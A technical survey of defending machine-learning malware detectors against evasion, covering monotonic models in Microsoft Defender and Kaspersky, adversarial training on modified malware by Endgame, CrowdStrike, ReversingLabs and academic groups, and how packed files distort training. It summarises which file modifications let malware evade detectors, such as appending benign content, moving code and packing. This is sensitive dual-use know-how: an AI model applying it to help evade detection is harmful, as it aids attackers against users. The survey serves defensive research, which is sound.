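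The difference of roughly 13 points, which Incer and colleagues call the cost of security, is the combined effect of the monotonic constraint and using half as many features. Separating the two effects would have required training a monotonic model and an ordinary one on the same features. The experiment also didn't test attacks on either model, so the claim that nobody can evade the monotonic one by adding features rests on the mathematics and on the researchers' judgement of what attackers can change.

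The false-positive rate is a bigger obstacle to applying these figures to a product. A rate of 1% is a thousand times the 1 in 100,000 that vendors may aim for, and the monotonic model detected much less malware as the rate fell. On the November 2013 data, versions of it detected 55.9% of malware at 0.56% false positives, 45.6% at 0.33% and 37.2% at 0.24%. An ordinary model detected 58.8% at 0.34%. These results don't show what would happen at 0.001%, but a vendor that relied on a monotonic model alone would probably miss most new malware.

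The researchers' remedy was to run both models and flag a file if either one does. In one pair, the monotonic model alone detected 55.9% of the malware and the ordinary model alone detected 69.4%. Together they detected 72.9%, with a false-positive rate of 1.1%, about the same as an ordinary model's. An attacker limited to additions could hide at most the 17.0% of malware that only the ordinary model detects. The monotonic model would still detect the other 55.9%, whatever the attacker added.

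The size of the cost depends on the design of the model. For Android malware, Herzog and colleagues trained several detectors on apps from 2021, updated them monthly, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024:

| Type of model | F1, ordinary | F1, monotonic |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| MalSets, the researchers' own design | 48.1% | 38.4% |

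The simulated attacks added code from harmless apps to malicious ones. None evaded any of the monotonic models, whereas the white-box attack evaded the non-monotonic models 96.4% of the time on average. MalSets scores each feature of an app separately and keeps only the highest value for each of 200 properties. Adding harmless features can't lower these values, so only the final step needs non-negative weights. MalSets also accepts features that never occurred in training, while the other models use a fixed list of 10,000 features.

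The accuracy lost to a monotonic constraint depends partly on the model's fixed list of features. A monotonic model can't flag malware without also flagging any harmless app that has all the same features and more. Herzog and colleagues found that this problem affected 32% of the malware with the list of 10,000 features, 14% with a list of 100,000 and 3% with no fixed list. The monotonic version of MalSets slightly outperforms ordinary boosted trees on this test, but its F1 score is a fifth lower than that of the unconstrained version. No vendor is known to have adopted the monotonic version.

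### Microsoft's deployment

Microsoft credits the paper by Incer and colleagues with the idea for its monotonic models. It deployed its first monotonic logistic regression models in Defender's cloud service in late 2018 and had three by July 2019, each for a different attack scenario. The models use only malicious features to score the client's description of a suspicious file.

Microsoft acknowledges that these models detect less malware overall than its unconstrained baseline, so it runs them alongside the baseline and uses another model to combine all the scores. Microsoft's *Inside out*, a 2019 overview of Defender's engines, describes the same arrangement.

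Combining the scores this way may not preserve the guarantee. In the pair that Incer and colleagues tested, the monotonic model could flag a file by itself. But when another model weighs all the scores together, additions to a file that lower the baseline's score may also lower the final score. The remaining protection depends on the weight given to the monotonic score, which Microsoft doesn't say.

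It does report that, in production, one of the three models "uniquely" blocked malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month. This presumably means that no other model would have blocked it, so the model had enough influence to change verdicts. The figure is much more informative than a laboratory result because it comes from real customers. It is also small for Defender, which by Microsoft's account caught 5 billion threats a month at the time. Devices and threats are different units, but the comparison suggests that the monotonic model covered a narrow gap and that other parts of the product did most of the blocking. The figure doesn't show how many of those devices encountered malware whose authors had deliberately added benign content.

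Microsoft's example is LockerGoga, ransomware that appeared in early 2019 and hit industrial companies. The attackers broke into a network and then used LockerGoga to encrypt the victim's data on a large scale. Microsoft shows a variant that carried a digital signature from a trusted certificate authority. An ordinary model may learn to treat such a signature as strong evidence that a file is harmless, because it usually is. A monotonic model that ignores signatures scores LockerGoga on the file's other features. Microsoft uses the example to illustrate how monotonic models can help, but doesn't report that one stopped a particular LockerGoga attack.

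The case also shows a weakness in the original research. Incer and colleagues assumed that malware authors could not obtain a trusted signature, so their model raised the score of files without one. An attacker who obtained a signature from a company on their list could lower the malware's score, and the guarantee would fail. The list was short and checked by hand, so this may have been rare. But Microsoft names three more malware families that abused certificates: ShadowHammer, Kovter and Balamid. Microsoft's models ignore signatures, which avoids the assumption but gives more harmless files high scores.

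Microsoft also argued that monotonic models were key to preventing the kind of attack that researchers had just demonstrated on Cylance's product using strings from a computer game. A single monotonic model over text features prevents this attack by definition, because adding strings to a file cannot lower its malice score.

### Kaspersky's models for program behaviour

Kaspersky had a second reason to want monotonic models. A behavioural model on a customer's machine has to score a program while it runs and stop it as soon as the score is high enough. As the program's log grows, an ordinary model may change its classification from malicious to harmless and back. Training it on unfinished logs doesn't solve this, because nobody can say how to label the first few minutes of a program that turns malicious later.

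*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) describes a model in which a new log line can raise the score but never lower it. This also prevents malware from lowering its score by adding benign behaviour. The paper gives the example of a model without this constraint that treats starting a process from a standard Windows folder as a sign of harmlessness. Malware could lower its score by starting several such processes alongside its usual activity.

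Every step from log to score has to meet the requirement:

1. The system turns the log into a graph that links each type of event, such as writing a file, to the arguments that occur with it, such as the file's name. New lines can only add to the graph.
2. It extracts patterns from the graph, each consisting of a set of event types and all the arguments they share. New lines can extend a pattern or create another, but never delete one.
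3. A layer of the network converts each pattern into 300 numbers. The researchers replaced the weights with their absolute values, so none is negative.
4. For each of the 300 positions, the network keeps the highest number found in any pattern. The ordinary version also used the minimum and the average, which a new pattern can lower.
5. A monotonic classifier computes the score from these numbers and from counts of common events, which also can only grow.

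The researchers trained on 2.9 million logs from Kaspersky's sandbox and tested on 1.2 million. They reported AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious log scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Complete logs | Real time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.999998 | 0.511 |
| Monotonic, linear | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Monotonic, four hidden layers | 0.992 | 0.992 |
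| Monotonic, min-max network | 0.994 | 0.994 |

In the real-time column, a log's score is the highest score the model gives it at any point as the log grows. A monotonic model reaches its highest score at the end of the log, so its two results are the same. The ordinary model does barely better than guessing, because many harmless programs briefly look malicious before later lines lower the score.

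The ordinary model might do better in practice than that result suggests. Kaspersky's researchers calculated it on only 1,000 logs, because scoring every stage of a log takes a long time, and they had never trained the ordinary model for this task. A vendor could also wait for a high score to persist before acting. Still, the experiment shows that a model that is nearly perfect on complete logs can be useless if the product acts on the first high score.

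The constraint reduces accuracy more than the difference between 0.994 and 0.999998 suggests. On complete logs, the ordinary model ranks about 2 pairs in a million the wrong way round, and the best monotonic one about 6,200. The paper gives no detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate, so it's hard to tell what this means for customers. Long-running programs could also be a problem. If a backup program runs for weeks and touches every file, its score can never fall, and logs from a laboratory sandbox may not show how often this would cause a false alarm.

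In exchange, analysts can see which events raised the score. One cryptocurrency miner's score rose when the program set itself to start automatically and when it stored the address of a mining server. A ransomware sample's score crossed the threshold after about 350 events, most of them files being read, changed and renamed. Stopping the program at that point would save the remaining files, but not the ones it had already encrypted.

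A year later, Chistyakov and Andreev wrote that Kaspersky had developed the concept for its behavioural machine-learning system, and called the models' predictions "provably stable" when malware adds harmless-looking activity. They gave no figures from customers' machines comparable to Microsoft's.

### Changes the guarantee doesn't cover

The guarantee that additions can't lower the score holds only if adding something to the file never lowers any of the features. Many common features break this condition, in particular histograms, which record what share of a file each byte value makes up. Suppose a suspicious byte value accounts for 200 of a file's 1,000 bytes, or 20%. If the attacker adds 1,000 other bytes, the share falls to 10%. Entropy can also rise or fall, because added data can make a section look more or less random. A model that is monotonic in such a feature can therefore still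 give the modified file a lower score.

Gimenez and colleagues tested how much this matters. They trained models on the EMBER features, which include histograms, and on 40 features chosen because attackers without the source code would find them hard to reduce. These include the number of sections, the number of imported functions and the total entropy of a section. For each model, they took 200 malicious Windows programs that it detected and ran eight automated black-box attacks on each program. The last column below gives the share of programs for which all eight attacks failed.

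| Features | Boosted trees | AUC | Malware still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Ordinary | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | Monotonic | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| 40 chosen features | Ordinary | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen features | Monotonic | 76.2% | 100% |

On the EMBER features, the constraint reduced accuracy and gave no protection. On the chosen features, the ordinary model already resisted nearly every attack, and the constraint stopped only two more of the 200 programs from evading detection while lowering AUC by 16 points. The attacks were off-the-shelf tools with a limit of 60 seconds each and no knowledge of the model. Judging by these figures, a vendor facing such attacks would do better to choose its features carefully and skip the constraint. An attacker with a copy of the model might evade the ordinary trees much more often, but the guarantee for the monotonic trees would still hold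 as long as the attacker can't lower the features' values.

Attackers can also substitute one feature for another, for example by having malware call a different Windows function that does the same job. The count for the old function then falls as the count for the new one rises. Gimenez and colleagues suggest counting calls to either function as a single feature, which the swap leaves unchanged. They also built a system called ERDALT that learns such combinations from examples of modified malware. On the EMBER features, ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0% and still detected 96.0% of the attacked programs. It can only learn to resist the kinds of modification in its examples, so the guarantee no longer covers attacks that nobody has collected yet.

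Removing malicious features is harder for the attacker, but a monotonic model offers no protection against it. By definition, the model's score falls or stays the same when a malicious feature disappears. Herzog and colleagues leave such attacks out of their tests and call removing malicious features without breaking the malware an open problem. Packing similarly hides malicious features from a static model, and staying idle in a sandbox hides them from a behavioural one. A feature that records whether a file is packed makes up for some of the loss from packing, and running the file in a sandbox can recover more because the program has to unpack itself to work.

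The guarantee also doesn't help detect malware that the model misses from the start, which was more than a third of the malware at the false-positive rates in Incer and colleagues' experiment.

### Whether vendors still use these models

Microsoft called monotonic models standard components of Defender in 2019, and Kaspersky's account dates from the same year. No known vendor statement from 2025 or 2026 gives newer figures or confirms that a current product uses such a model. The engines Microsoft documented for Defender in 2025 may well still include monotonic models. Vendors seldom publish the constraints on their models, so the lack of recent statements is only weak evidence that they have stopped using monotonic ones.

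Researchers are still trying to reduce the accuracy lost to monotonic constraints, but the 2025 and 2026 papers both find that the loss remains substantial. A vendor is therefore unlikely to have replaced its ordinary models with monotonic ones. If Microsoft and Kaspersky still use monotonic models, they probably use them in the supporting role Microsoft described, to catch some of the malware that evades the other models by including benign content.

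## Training on modified malware

In adversarial data augmentation, a vendor adds modified malware, labelled as malicious, to the training data so that the model learns to ignore the modifications. The method works with any kind of model. Unlike a monotonic model, the retrained model can still treat some features as signs of a harmless file, so it may lose less accuracy. However, the method doesn't guarantee protection. The protection depends on which modifications the vendor trains on, and the vendor can measure it only by attacking the retrained model.

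### The procedure

A vendor that hardens a static model in this way goes through six steps:

1. Choose modifications that an attacker could make without breaking the malware, such as appending data to the file or adding sections the program never uses.
2. Generate variants of known malware, either by applying the modifications at random or by searching for the ones that lower the current model's score.
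3. Run the variants in a sandbox to confirm that they still work and do what the original did.
4. Give each variant the same label as the original file.
5. Mix the variants with unmodified files and train the model on both.
6. Set the threshold to the same false-positive rate as before, then measure detection on new malware, using modifications that the vendor held out of the training data.

The labels in step 4 seem obvious, since modified malware is still malware. But if every modified file in the training data is malicious, the model may learn that modification itself is a sign of malice. Many harmless installers also carry appended data, for example, and the model might start to flag them. A vendor can reduce this risk by modifying harmless files too and labelling them as harmless. (Attackers who plant mislabelled files in the training data cause a different problem, called poisoning.)

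The vendor has to reset the threshold in step 6 because training on extra malware can raise the scores of all files. At the old threshold, the new model might detect more modified malware only because it flags more files of every kind.

The strength of the test attacks also matters. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 detectors for Windows malware, using attacks that range from changing a few bytes to adding megabytes, and records how the detection rate falls as the changes grow. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for testing each model against a single version of an attack. A test at one megabyte would give the same result for a model that fails after a few bytes and one that fails only after a megabyte, even though the first is much less reliable.

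### Early experiments

Researchers at security companies had tried most of this procedure by 2018. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) described an experiment from the vendor Endgame. The researchers built an attack program that tried sequences of up to ten changes to a file. The program received a reward whenever the file evaded the detector, so it gradually learned which changes worked. The detector was an ensemble of decision trees that the researchers had trained on 100,000 files.

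The attack program found 1,543 ransomware variants that the detector missed. The researchers added these to the training data and retrained the detector. They then ran the attack on 200 ransomware files that neither the detector nor the attack program had processed before, and the evasion rate fell from 12% to 8%.

That is a difference of at most eight files out of 200, and chance could explain part of it. The researchers had also trained the attack program to evade the old detector and didn't retrain it against the new one. A real attacker would keep trying and might get more files past the new detector.

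Anderson and colleagues also found two faults in their own variants. They ran ten evasive files from a related experiment in a virtual machine, and only eight worked properly, although every change was supposed to leave the program intact. The software library that edited the files also left traces, such as unusual section names. A model trained on these files could learn to recognise the library instead of the malware. It would then do well in tests that used the same library without getting any better at stopping attackers who used other tools.

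Trend Micro's *Making Machine Learning Systems Robust for Security*, also from 2018, shows how much of the work can go into step 3. The company defined 32 ways to modify a malicious program, combined them automatically, and found in sandbox tests that only about 3% of the resulting files still ran. With random combinations, about one file in 500 both worked and went undetected. When the search used the model's score to build on the most promising files, the figure rose to one in 60.

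Trend Micro concluded that products should hide the model's score from users, and that vendors should generate modified malware and retrain on it throughout a model's life. It published no figures on how much retraining helped, and it still considered a combination of defences the most effective protection.

### CrowdStrike's pipeline

CrowdStrike's *Leveraging the Dark Side* (2023) describes the Adversarial Pipeline, a system that automatically produces working variants of malware. It has a set of generators for each supported file format, and each generator applies attacks from a configurable list. One might add a megabyte of random English words to a malicious file, and another might add sections of code from clean programs. The generators run in parallel and can quickly produce millions of different files. CrowdStrike's researchers can add new attacks, including ones that outsiders have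 published.

The resulting files are real programs that CrowdStrike can run on a machine with its Falcon sensor. The company contrasts them with the "sterile" samples that purely mathematical methods produce. A working file has all the side effects of a modification. If a generator appends a megabyte of text, the file's size, entropy and byte counts change too, and the model trains on the combination it would see in a real attack.

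CrowdStrike reports that training on the new samples increased the "retention of malware samples at high confidence levels" by 19%. This presumably means more of the malware kept a high score after modification. The company doesn't define high confidence or say whether the 19% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points.

CrowdStrike's second result comes from data it had selected to resemble real files. As the researchers added more modified samples to the training data in several steps, an experimental model's detection rate rose from 80% to 90% at a fixed false-positive rate, so it missed half as much malware. CrowdStrike saw an improvement over a wide range of false-positive rates but doesn't say which rate the 80% and 90% belong to, so the gain may be different at the very low rates that products need. It gives no comparable figure for the models in its product, and it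 describes static machine learning as only one layer of its defence, alongside models that judge behaviour.

### ReversingLabs' changes to feature lists

ReversingLabs, a vendor of file-analysis and software supply-chain security products, has a model for Windows programs that takes a list of features as input. During training, the company changes entries in this list instead of building modified files. Many of the features are "indicators", short readable statements about what a file contains or can do.

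ReversingLabs changes two groups of features that it considers poor evidence of malicious behaviour. The first contains indicators that appear only in harmless files. Adding these to a file's list of indicators imitates adding benign content to the file itself. The second records header irregularities, which are more common in malware. When ReversingLabs tested its original model on millions of files, adding harmless indicators pushed verdicts towards harmless and changing the header features pushed them towards malicious, so modifications could cause false positives as well as missed malware.

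The company then trained a new model with random changes to both groups of features. It tested both models by making up to ten random changes to each file's list and counting how many verdicts flipped. The new model's verdicts flipped much less often than the original's, both from malicious to benign and the reverse, and the total number of flips fell almost to zero. ReversingLabs says that the new model performed as well as the old one on unmodified files, and that it will harden all its models for PE files this way. It therefore commits more clearly to using the method in products than CrowdStrike does in either of its publications.

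The method is fast because it only changes a few numbers, whereas building a working variant of a program can take anywhere from seconds to hours. Step 3 is also unnecessary because there is no modified program that could crash. ReversingLabs can make several new variants of every file during training and cover changes for which nobody has yet written an attack.

This training may miss side effects. Copying text from a harmless program into malware also changes the file's size and entropy, and perhaps the number of sections. If the training changes only the indicator for the text, the model trains on a combination of features that may never occur in a real file instead of the one the copying would produce. Features outside the two chosen groups get no protection. ReversingLabs also leaves out modifications that change how the program behaves when run.

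ReversingLabs tested its model on the same kind of random changes it had used in training. The test shows that the model learned to handle these changes, but not what would happen if an attacker looked for the ten most damaging ones.

### CrowdStrike's twin penalty

CrowdStrike's *Hardening Neural Networks for Computer Security Against Adversarial Attack* (2019), by the data scientist David Elkind, describes a different way to use modified copies. For every file x in the training data, the method makes a "twin" x′ by appending random text to the end of the file, where it doesn't affect how the program runs. Both go through the neural network. Let h(x) be the list of numbers that an inner layer of the network computes for x, called its hidden representation. Training then minimises

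classification error + λ · ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖,

where ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ is the distance between the two lists and λ determines how heavily it counts.

Ordinary augmentation requires only that the network classify the modified file correctly. The penalty is stricter because it reaches zero only if the appended text leaves the hidden representation unchanged. The network therefore has to ignore the features that the text changes, or at least the changes themselves.

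Values of 0.01 and 0.001 for λ worked well. Larger values made the model less accurate, probably because a network can also reduce the penalty by giving all files similar representations, which makes malware harder to distinguish from harmless software.

Elkind tested the method on the public EMBER data. He repeatedly added random text to malware that the model had detected, as an attacker might, to see whether the files would eventually evade detection. The networks trained with the penalty detected more of these files than the ordinary network at every value of λ, and the difference was statistically significant.

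He expected the penalty to work against unused sections and imports as well, but could not test this properly. The library he used to make these changes failed to read some of the resulting files, so he couldn't extract their features. The same library had left traces in Endgame's variants.

CrowdStrike says the results don't indicate how well its own models work, because its products use different data and features. The experiment is therefore evidence only for the method, and CrowdStrike doesn't say that Falcon's models use the penalty.

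### Random changes and guided attacks

Vendors' results are hard to judge without knowing whether training on random changes protects against an attacker who chooses changes deliberately. The mathematics suggests a reason to doubt it. Let P(x) be all the variants of a file x that an attacker could make, y the file's correct label, and L the error of the model f. Full adversarial training looks for the model that minimises the sum, over all training files, of

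w · max L(f(x′), y) + (1 − w) · L(f(x), y),

where the maximum is over all variants x′ in P(x), and the weight w is often 0.5. The first term is the error on the variant that fools the current model most. Random augmentation replaces this worst case with an arbitrary variant, which is usually much less evasive. Kaspersky's failed attempt to harden a network with random noise was of this kind.

In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches on MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes. They used three white-box attacks: replacing instructions with equivalent ones, moving blocks of code and filling the gaps with instructions that do nothing, and appending bytes to the file. Each attack has a random version and a guided version, which uses the model's gradient to choose the changes. They trained models on one version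 or the other, then attacked each model with the guided version, using 100 malicious files. An attack succeeded if the file's score fell below the threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate.

| Attack | Success against the original model | After training on random changes | After training on guided changes (best result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving code | 90% | 78% | 5% |
| Appending bytes | 84% | 79% | 30% |
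| Replacing instructions | 26% | 26% | 6% |

Training on random changes barely helped, and random variants were not much faster to make than guided ones. For two of the attacks, the guided variants took at most 20% longer, and for the third they took about a quarter of the time.

Training helped even when the guided variants were weaker than the attacks used in testing. In Lucas and colleagues' tests, attacks made up to 200 passes over a file. Training on variants made with a single pass of the code-moving attack cut that attack's success rate from 90% to 30%, and training on variants made with ten passes cut it to 9%.

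By this standard, the vendors' figures are weak evidence of resistance to a determined attacker. ReversingLabs used random changes for both training and testing. CrowdStrike did the same in the twin experiment, although the attacker there could retry. CrowdStrike's 2023 figures come from attacks that its staff configured in advance. The two it describes add random words or clean code. Others may be guided, since the company adopts published methods, but it reports none that adapted to the retrained model. Trend Micro and Endgame searched for changes that fooled their models, but Trend Micro gave no results for a retrained model, and Endgame's attack program had adapted only to the model before retraining.

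Resistance to random changes still has some value, because some attackers don't have access to the model's gradients and simply try changes until one works. In Endgame's experiment, random changes let 9% of the ransomware evade the original model, compared with 12% for the trained attack program.

### Whether the variants have to work

If guided changes matter so much, the vendor may not need modified files that still run. In 2023, Lucas and colleagues also trained MalConv on files in which they overwrote the most influential bytes with the most evasive values they could find, even if this stopped the program from running. This gave some protection against all three attacks, but detection of unmodified malware fell from 96% to 86%.

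A year later, Lucas, Lin and colleagues improved the method in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*. The new version keeps the damaged files closer to the originals, makes the changes resemble those in real attacks more closely, and discourages the model from relying on a few bytes. Compared with models trained on working variants, the new models were on average 54% more robust and 7% more accurate on unmodified files, and took 91% less computation to train. The best models limited the strongest attack to a success rate below 20% while detecting over 95% of unmodified malware at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

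These results support ReversingLabs' decision not to build files, but they don't support its use of random changes. They also weaken CrowdStrike's objection to "sterile" samples, at least for networks that read raw bytes.

### A commercial antivirus company's model

*How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) describes the most demanding test of a commercial design. The researchers worked with an antivirus company that uses the tested model as one component of its product. The paper doesn't name the product, but one of the researchers worked at Gen Digital, an antivirus vendor. The model is a neural network that scores a program's behaviour from the report a sandbox writes about it. Its inputs are lists of the files and registry keys the program used, the commands it executed, the system functions it looked up, and similar entries in 13 categories.

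The researchers trained the network on their own reports on 8,600 harmless and 17,600 malicious programs. They ran each program for 150 seconds without an internet connection. For the attack, they listed the changes someone could make to a finished program without its source code. An attacker can add any kind of entry to the report by making the program do extra things. The attacker can also replace most entries, for example by using a different file name, but replacing a system function might break the program. The attacker can't remove entries.

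An attack program then learned through trial and reward, as Endgame's had, which changes made a malicious report look harmless. A tool showed it which entries most influenced the verdict. After each of 15 rounds of attacks, the researchers added the altered reports to the training data with their correct labels, retrained the network and let the attack program adapt to it.

To test the finished network, the researchers trained a new attack program against it from scratch, using programs they had held out. The altered reports from the last round would have been a poor test because the attack program that made them had also produced the training data. The new attack program could make up to 1,000 or 2,000 changes per report, and the average report had about 1,000 entries.

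| Training | Attack success, 1,000 changes | Attack success, 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unmodified files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| With gradient-guided changes | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| With feasible changes, 15 rounds | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

Ten changes were often enough to evade the network before it was hardened. After hardening, an attacker with full knowledge of the network almost never evaded it, even when able to rewrite the equivalent of the whole report. Accuracy on ordinary files did not fall.

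The researchers also looked at which entries determined the verdicts. The original network gave a lot of weight to files, whose names an attacker can easily change. Over the 15 rounds, registry keys, executed commands and system functions became more important. Training thus shifted the network towards evidence that is harder to fake, which the designers of monotonic models have to select by hand.

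The gradient-guided training in the second row failed, even though gradients had worked well for raw bytes. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues explain that the gradient often points to reports that no real program could produce, so the network learns to resist attacks that nobody can carry out. The files that Lucas and colleagues damaged in 2024 were also unrealistic, but they resembled the attacks in the test. Together, the two studies suggest that a training example must be hard for the current model and similar to something an attacker can do, even if it isn't a working program.

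Computing time also explains why the researchers changed reports instead of programs. Running every variant for 150 seconds would have taken about seven years on their equipment, while changing the reports took 45 hours. They made each change consistently to keep the reports realistic, so a renamed file had its new name everywhere. They checked on a handful of real programs that such changes were possible and didn't break the malware.

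The attacks' success rate of zero is impressive, but it comes from a narrow test. The malware came from only three families, which the researchers chose because they show their behaviour without an internet connection. All the harmless programs came from a single software collection, so telling them from the malware was probably easier than it is for a commercial product. An attack counted as successful if it lowered the malice score to 0.5 or less. A vendor that wants very few false alarms might have to set a higher threshold, which would be easier for attackers to get under. The paper gives overall accuracy, which doesn't show how many harmless files the network flagged.

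The researchers also offer a theoretical guarantee that if the best possible attacker succeeds with probability 1 − p, the model is robust with probability p. But nobody knows whether a trained attack program is the best possible one. Its failure is strong evidence that evasion is difficult with these particular changes, but a better attacker might still succeed. Most malware authors have their source code, so they can also make changes that the study left out. It is unknown whether the company has put a hardened version into its product.

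### Attacks that were not in the training data

A vendor can't train on modifications nobody has thought of, so it matters how far the protection extends to new ones. Lucas and colleagues tested this by attacking models with methods they hadn't been trained on. The table compares three versions of MalConv, and the second row is an average over several settings.

| Training | Success of moving code | Success of replacing instructions | Success of appending bytes | Unmodified malware detected at 0.1% false positives |
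|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96.1% |
| On moved code only | 14% | 15% | 65% | 94.8% |
| On all three attacks | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91.2% |

Training on malware with moved code protected the model well against that kind of change and gave some protection against replaced instructions, probably because both alter the program's code. It did little against appended bytes, and malware modified that way still evaded the model about two-thirds of the time.

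Lucas and colleagues then tested the model trained on all three attacks against other modifications it had not seen in training, such as renaming and adding sections. It detected 49% of the modified files, compared with 23% for the original model.

Broader training also reduces detection of ordinary malware. At the same false-positive rate, the model trained on all three attacks missed 8.8% of unmodified malware, while the original missed 3.9%. Hardening therefore lowers detection of ordinary malware by about 5 percentage points, but it raises detection of malware with moved code by about 76. If moving code is the only attack in use, a rough calculation shows that a vendor running only the hardened model would detect less malware than before when under about 6% of all malware uses the attack.

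Training on larger modifications can make a model much worse at detecting malware. When Lucas and colleagues trained on files with up to 5% appended bytes instead of 1%, detection of unmodified malware fell to 17%, and files with appended bytes evaded the model more often than before. A vendor therefore has to repeat the measurement in step 6 each time it changes the training mix.

These drawbacks may be smaller for the models that vendors use most. Kaspersky's tree ensembles and the models of CrowdStrike and ReversingLabs work from extracted features instead of raw bytes. Ponte and colleagues found that models with such features generally withstood attacks and the passage of time better than most neural networks that read bytes directly. Such models have less to gain from training on modified malware, and they may lose a different amount of accuracy.

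Training on modified malware is also slow. The original version of the instruction-replacing attack took over an hour per file, so a single pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years. The researchers cut this to between one and ten days by simplifying the attacks, fixing slow code and using 13 servers. They could also use only unpacked 32-bit programs that their software could disassemble and that the original model classified with high confidence. More than a third of the malware in their training data didn't qualify.

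## Handling packed and obfuscated files in training

Lucas and colleagues left packed programs out of their experiments with modified malware. A vendor can't do this, because both malware and harmless software on customers' machines are often packed. The vendor has to decide what a static model should learn from such files, and whether the model should classify them at all.

### What packing leaves visible

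Gibert, Totosis and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Packing on Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection and Classification*, tested eight tools that represent the main ways to wrap a program. "Packing" here covers packers, crypters and protectors. A packer in the narrow sense, such as UPX, compresses the program's code, data and resources and adds a short routine, called a stub, that restores the original program in memory and starts it when the file runs. A crypter encrypts the program instead. Hyperion, for example, uses a random key and puts the encrypted program in a container that decrypts and loads it. A protector, such as Themida or Enigma, also tries to stop people from analysing the program. It may look for debuggers, check for tampering, or translate code into instructions for its own virtual machine.

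Static features of a packed file mostly describe the packer's wrapper. Readable strings disappear, entropy rises, and the list of imported functions may shrink to little more than the unpacking stub needs. UPX, for instance, keeps only one imported function from each library the original program used. Gibert and colleagues found that five models could each identify the packer used on a file with over 99% accuracy. If most files from one packer are malicious in the training data, a model can easily learn to detect the packer instead of the malware.

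### Label balance

Software companies pack their programs to make them smaller, protect their code from copying and prevent licence abuse. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of 3 million downloads from 2014 in which 58% of malicious files and 54% of harmless ones used known packers.

Suppose a vendor's training data looks different, with 80% of the malware packed but only 10% of the harmless files. With 1,000 files of each kind, 800 malicious and 100 harmless files are packed. The probability that a packed file is malicious is then

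800 / (800 + 100) = 89%.

In this data, packing is good evidence that a file is malicious, and a model can learn to rely on it. But at the ratio of 80 harmless files to one malicious file that Nguyen and colleagues cite, 1,000 malicious files come with 80,000 harmless ones, of which 8,000 are packed. Only 800 of the 8,800 packed files, or 9%, are malicious, so a product that blocked every packed file would mostly block harmless ones. With the percentages from the 2014 study, packing barely helps to identify malicious files even when the classes are the same size, because only 580 of 1,120 packed files, or 52%, would be malicious.

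Even when similar percentages of malicious and harmless files are packed, a particular packer can be much more common in one class. The BODMAS collection, which Gibert and colleagues used, has 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless Windows programs. By their counts, about 62% of the malware and 52% of the harmless files are packed, but 9,674 malicious files are packed with UPX, compared with only 1,812 harmless ones. If the classes were the same size, a file packed with UPX would be 88% likely to be malicious, almost the same as in the invented example. A vendor therefore has to balance each packer separately.

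The labels may also be wrong. Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10 with Themida and submitted them to VirusTotal, where more than ten engines flagged 564 of them. Incer and colleagues' threshold of four engines would label all 564 as malware. Training on such labels passes the error on to the new model.

### Four ways to handle packed files

A vendor can deal with packed files in several ways, and can combine them:

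- Unpack the file or run it in an emulator before extracting features, so that the model sees the program instead of the wrapper.
- Pack copies of known malware and known harmless programs and add both to the training data. This is cheap, and the vendor already knows the correct labels.
- Balance the training data so that each packer is equally common among malicious and harmless files. The packer's identity then no longer predicts the label.
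- Send packed files to behavioural analysis.

Aghakhani and colleagues provide the most thorough evidence on what training alone can achieve.

### What static models could and couldn't learn

The researchers collected 50,724 Windows programs from a commercial security vendor and from EMBER: 33,681 packed malicious, 12,647 packed harmless and 4,396 unpacked harmless files. They identified packed files by running the programs in the vendor's sandbox, which detects programs that write code into memory and then jump to it. They also used a second dynamic analysis tool and several packer signatures.

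They then packed these files with nine tools: Obsidium, Themida, PECompact, Petite, UPX, kkrunchy, MPRESS, tElock and PELock. They also wrote a tenth, AES-Encrypter, which encrypts the whole program. Some tools failed on many files, but the researchers still obtained 341,444 packed programs, about 95% of which behaved like the originals. They extracted up to 56,543 static features from every file. They report results for a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) and say that neural networks and other models gave similar results.

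A model trained on unpacked harmless files and packed malware flagged 23.4% of packed harmless files but only 2.6% of unpacked ones. In another test, a model was trained on harmless files from four packers and malware from five others, then tested with the packers swapped. Its accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.6%, far below chance, because it had learned to recognise the packers.

Adding packed harmless files to the training data reduced false positives on packed programs. On the files the researchers had packed themselves, the false-positive rate for these programs fell from 99.8% to 16.0% as the packed share of the harmless training files rose from zero to 100%. The model also needs unpacked examples. On the original collection, replacing all the unpacked harmless training files with packed ones raised the false-positive rate for unpacked programs from 3.2% to 16.2%.

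The model could learn something from packed files because most packers leave traces of the original program. For example, many packers leave the headers of CAB archives, a compressed format, readable in a program's resources. These headers were more common in harmless files, so the model used them as evidence that a file was harmless. But the headers don't show what the program does, and the evidence disappears if the packer removes them or can't pack files that contain them.

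The next table shows how well the model coped with familiar and unfamiliar packers. The ranges cover the nine packers.

| Training data | Test data | Harmless files flagged | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One packer | The same packer | 3.5–9.9% | 2.7–8.9% |
| Eight packers | The ninth packer | 5.2–83.1% | 2.0–4.5% |
| Original collection | Each of the nine packers | 43.4–100% | 0–1.7% |
| All nine packers | Packed files from the original collection | 7.3% | 41.8% |

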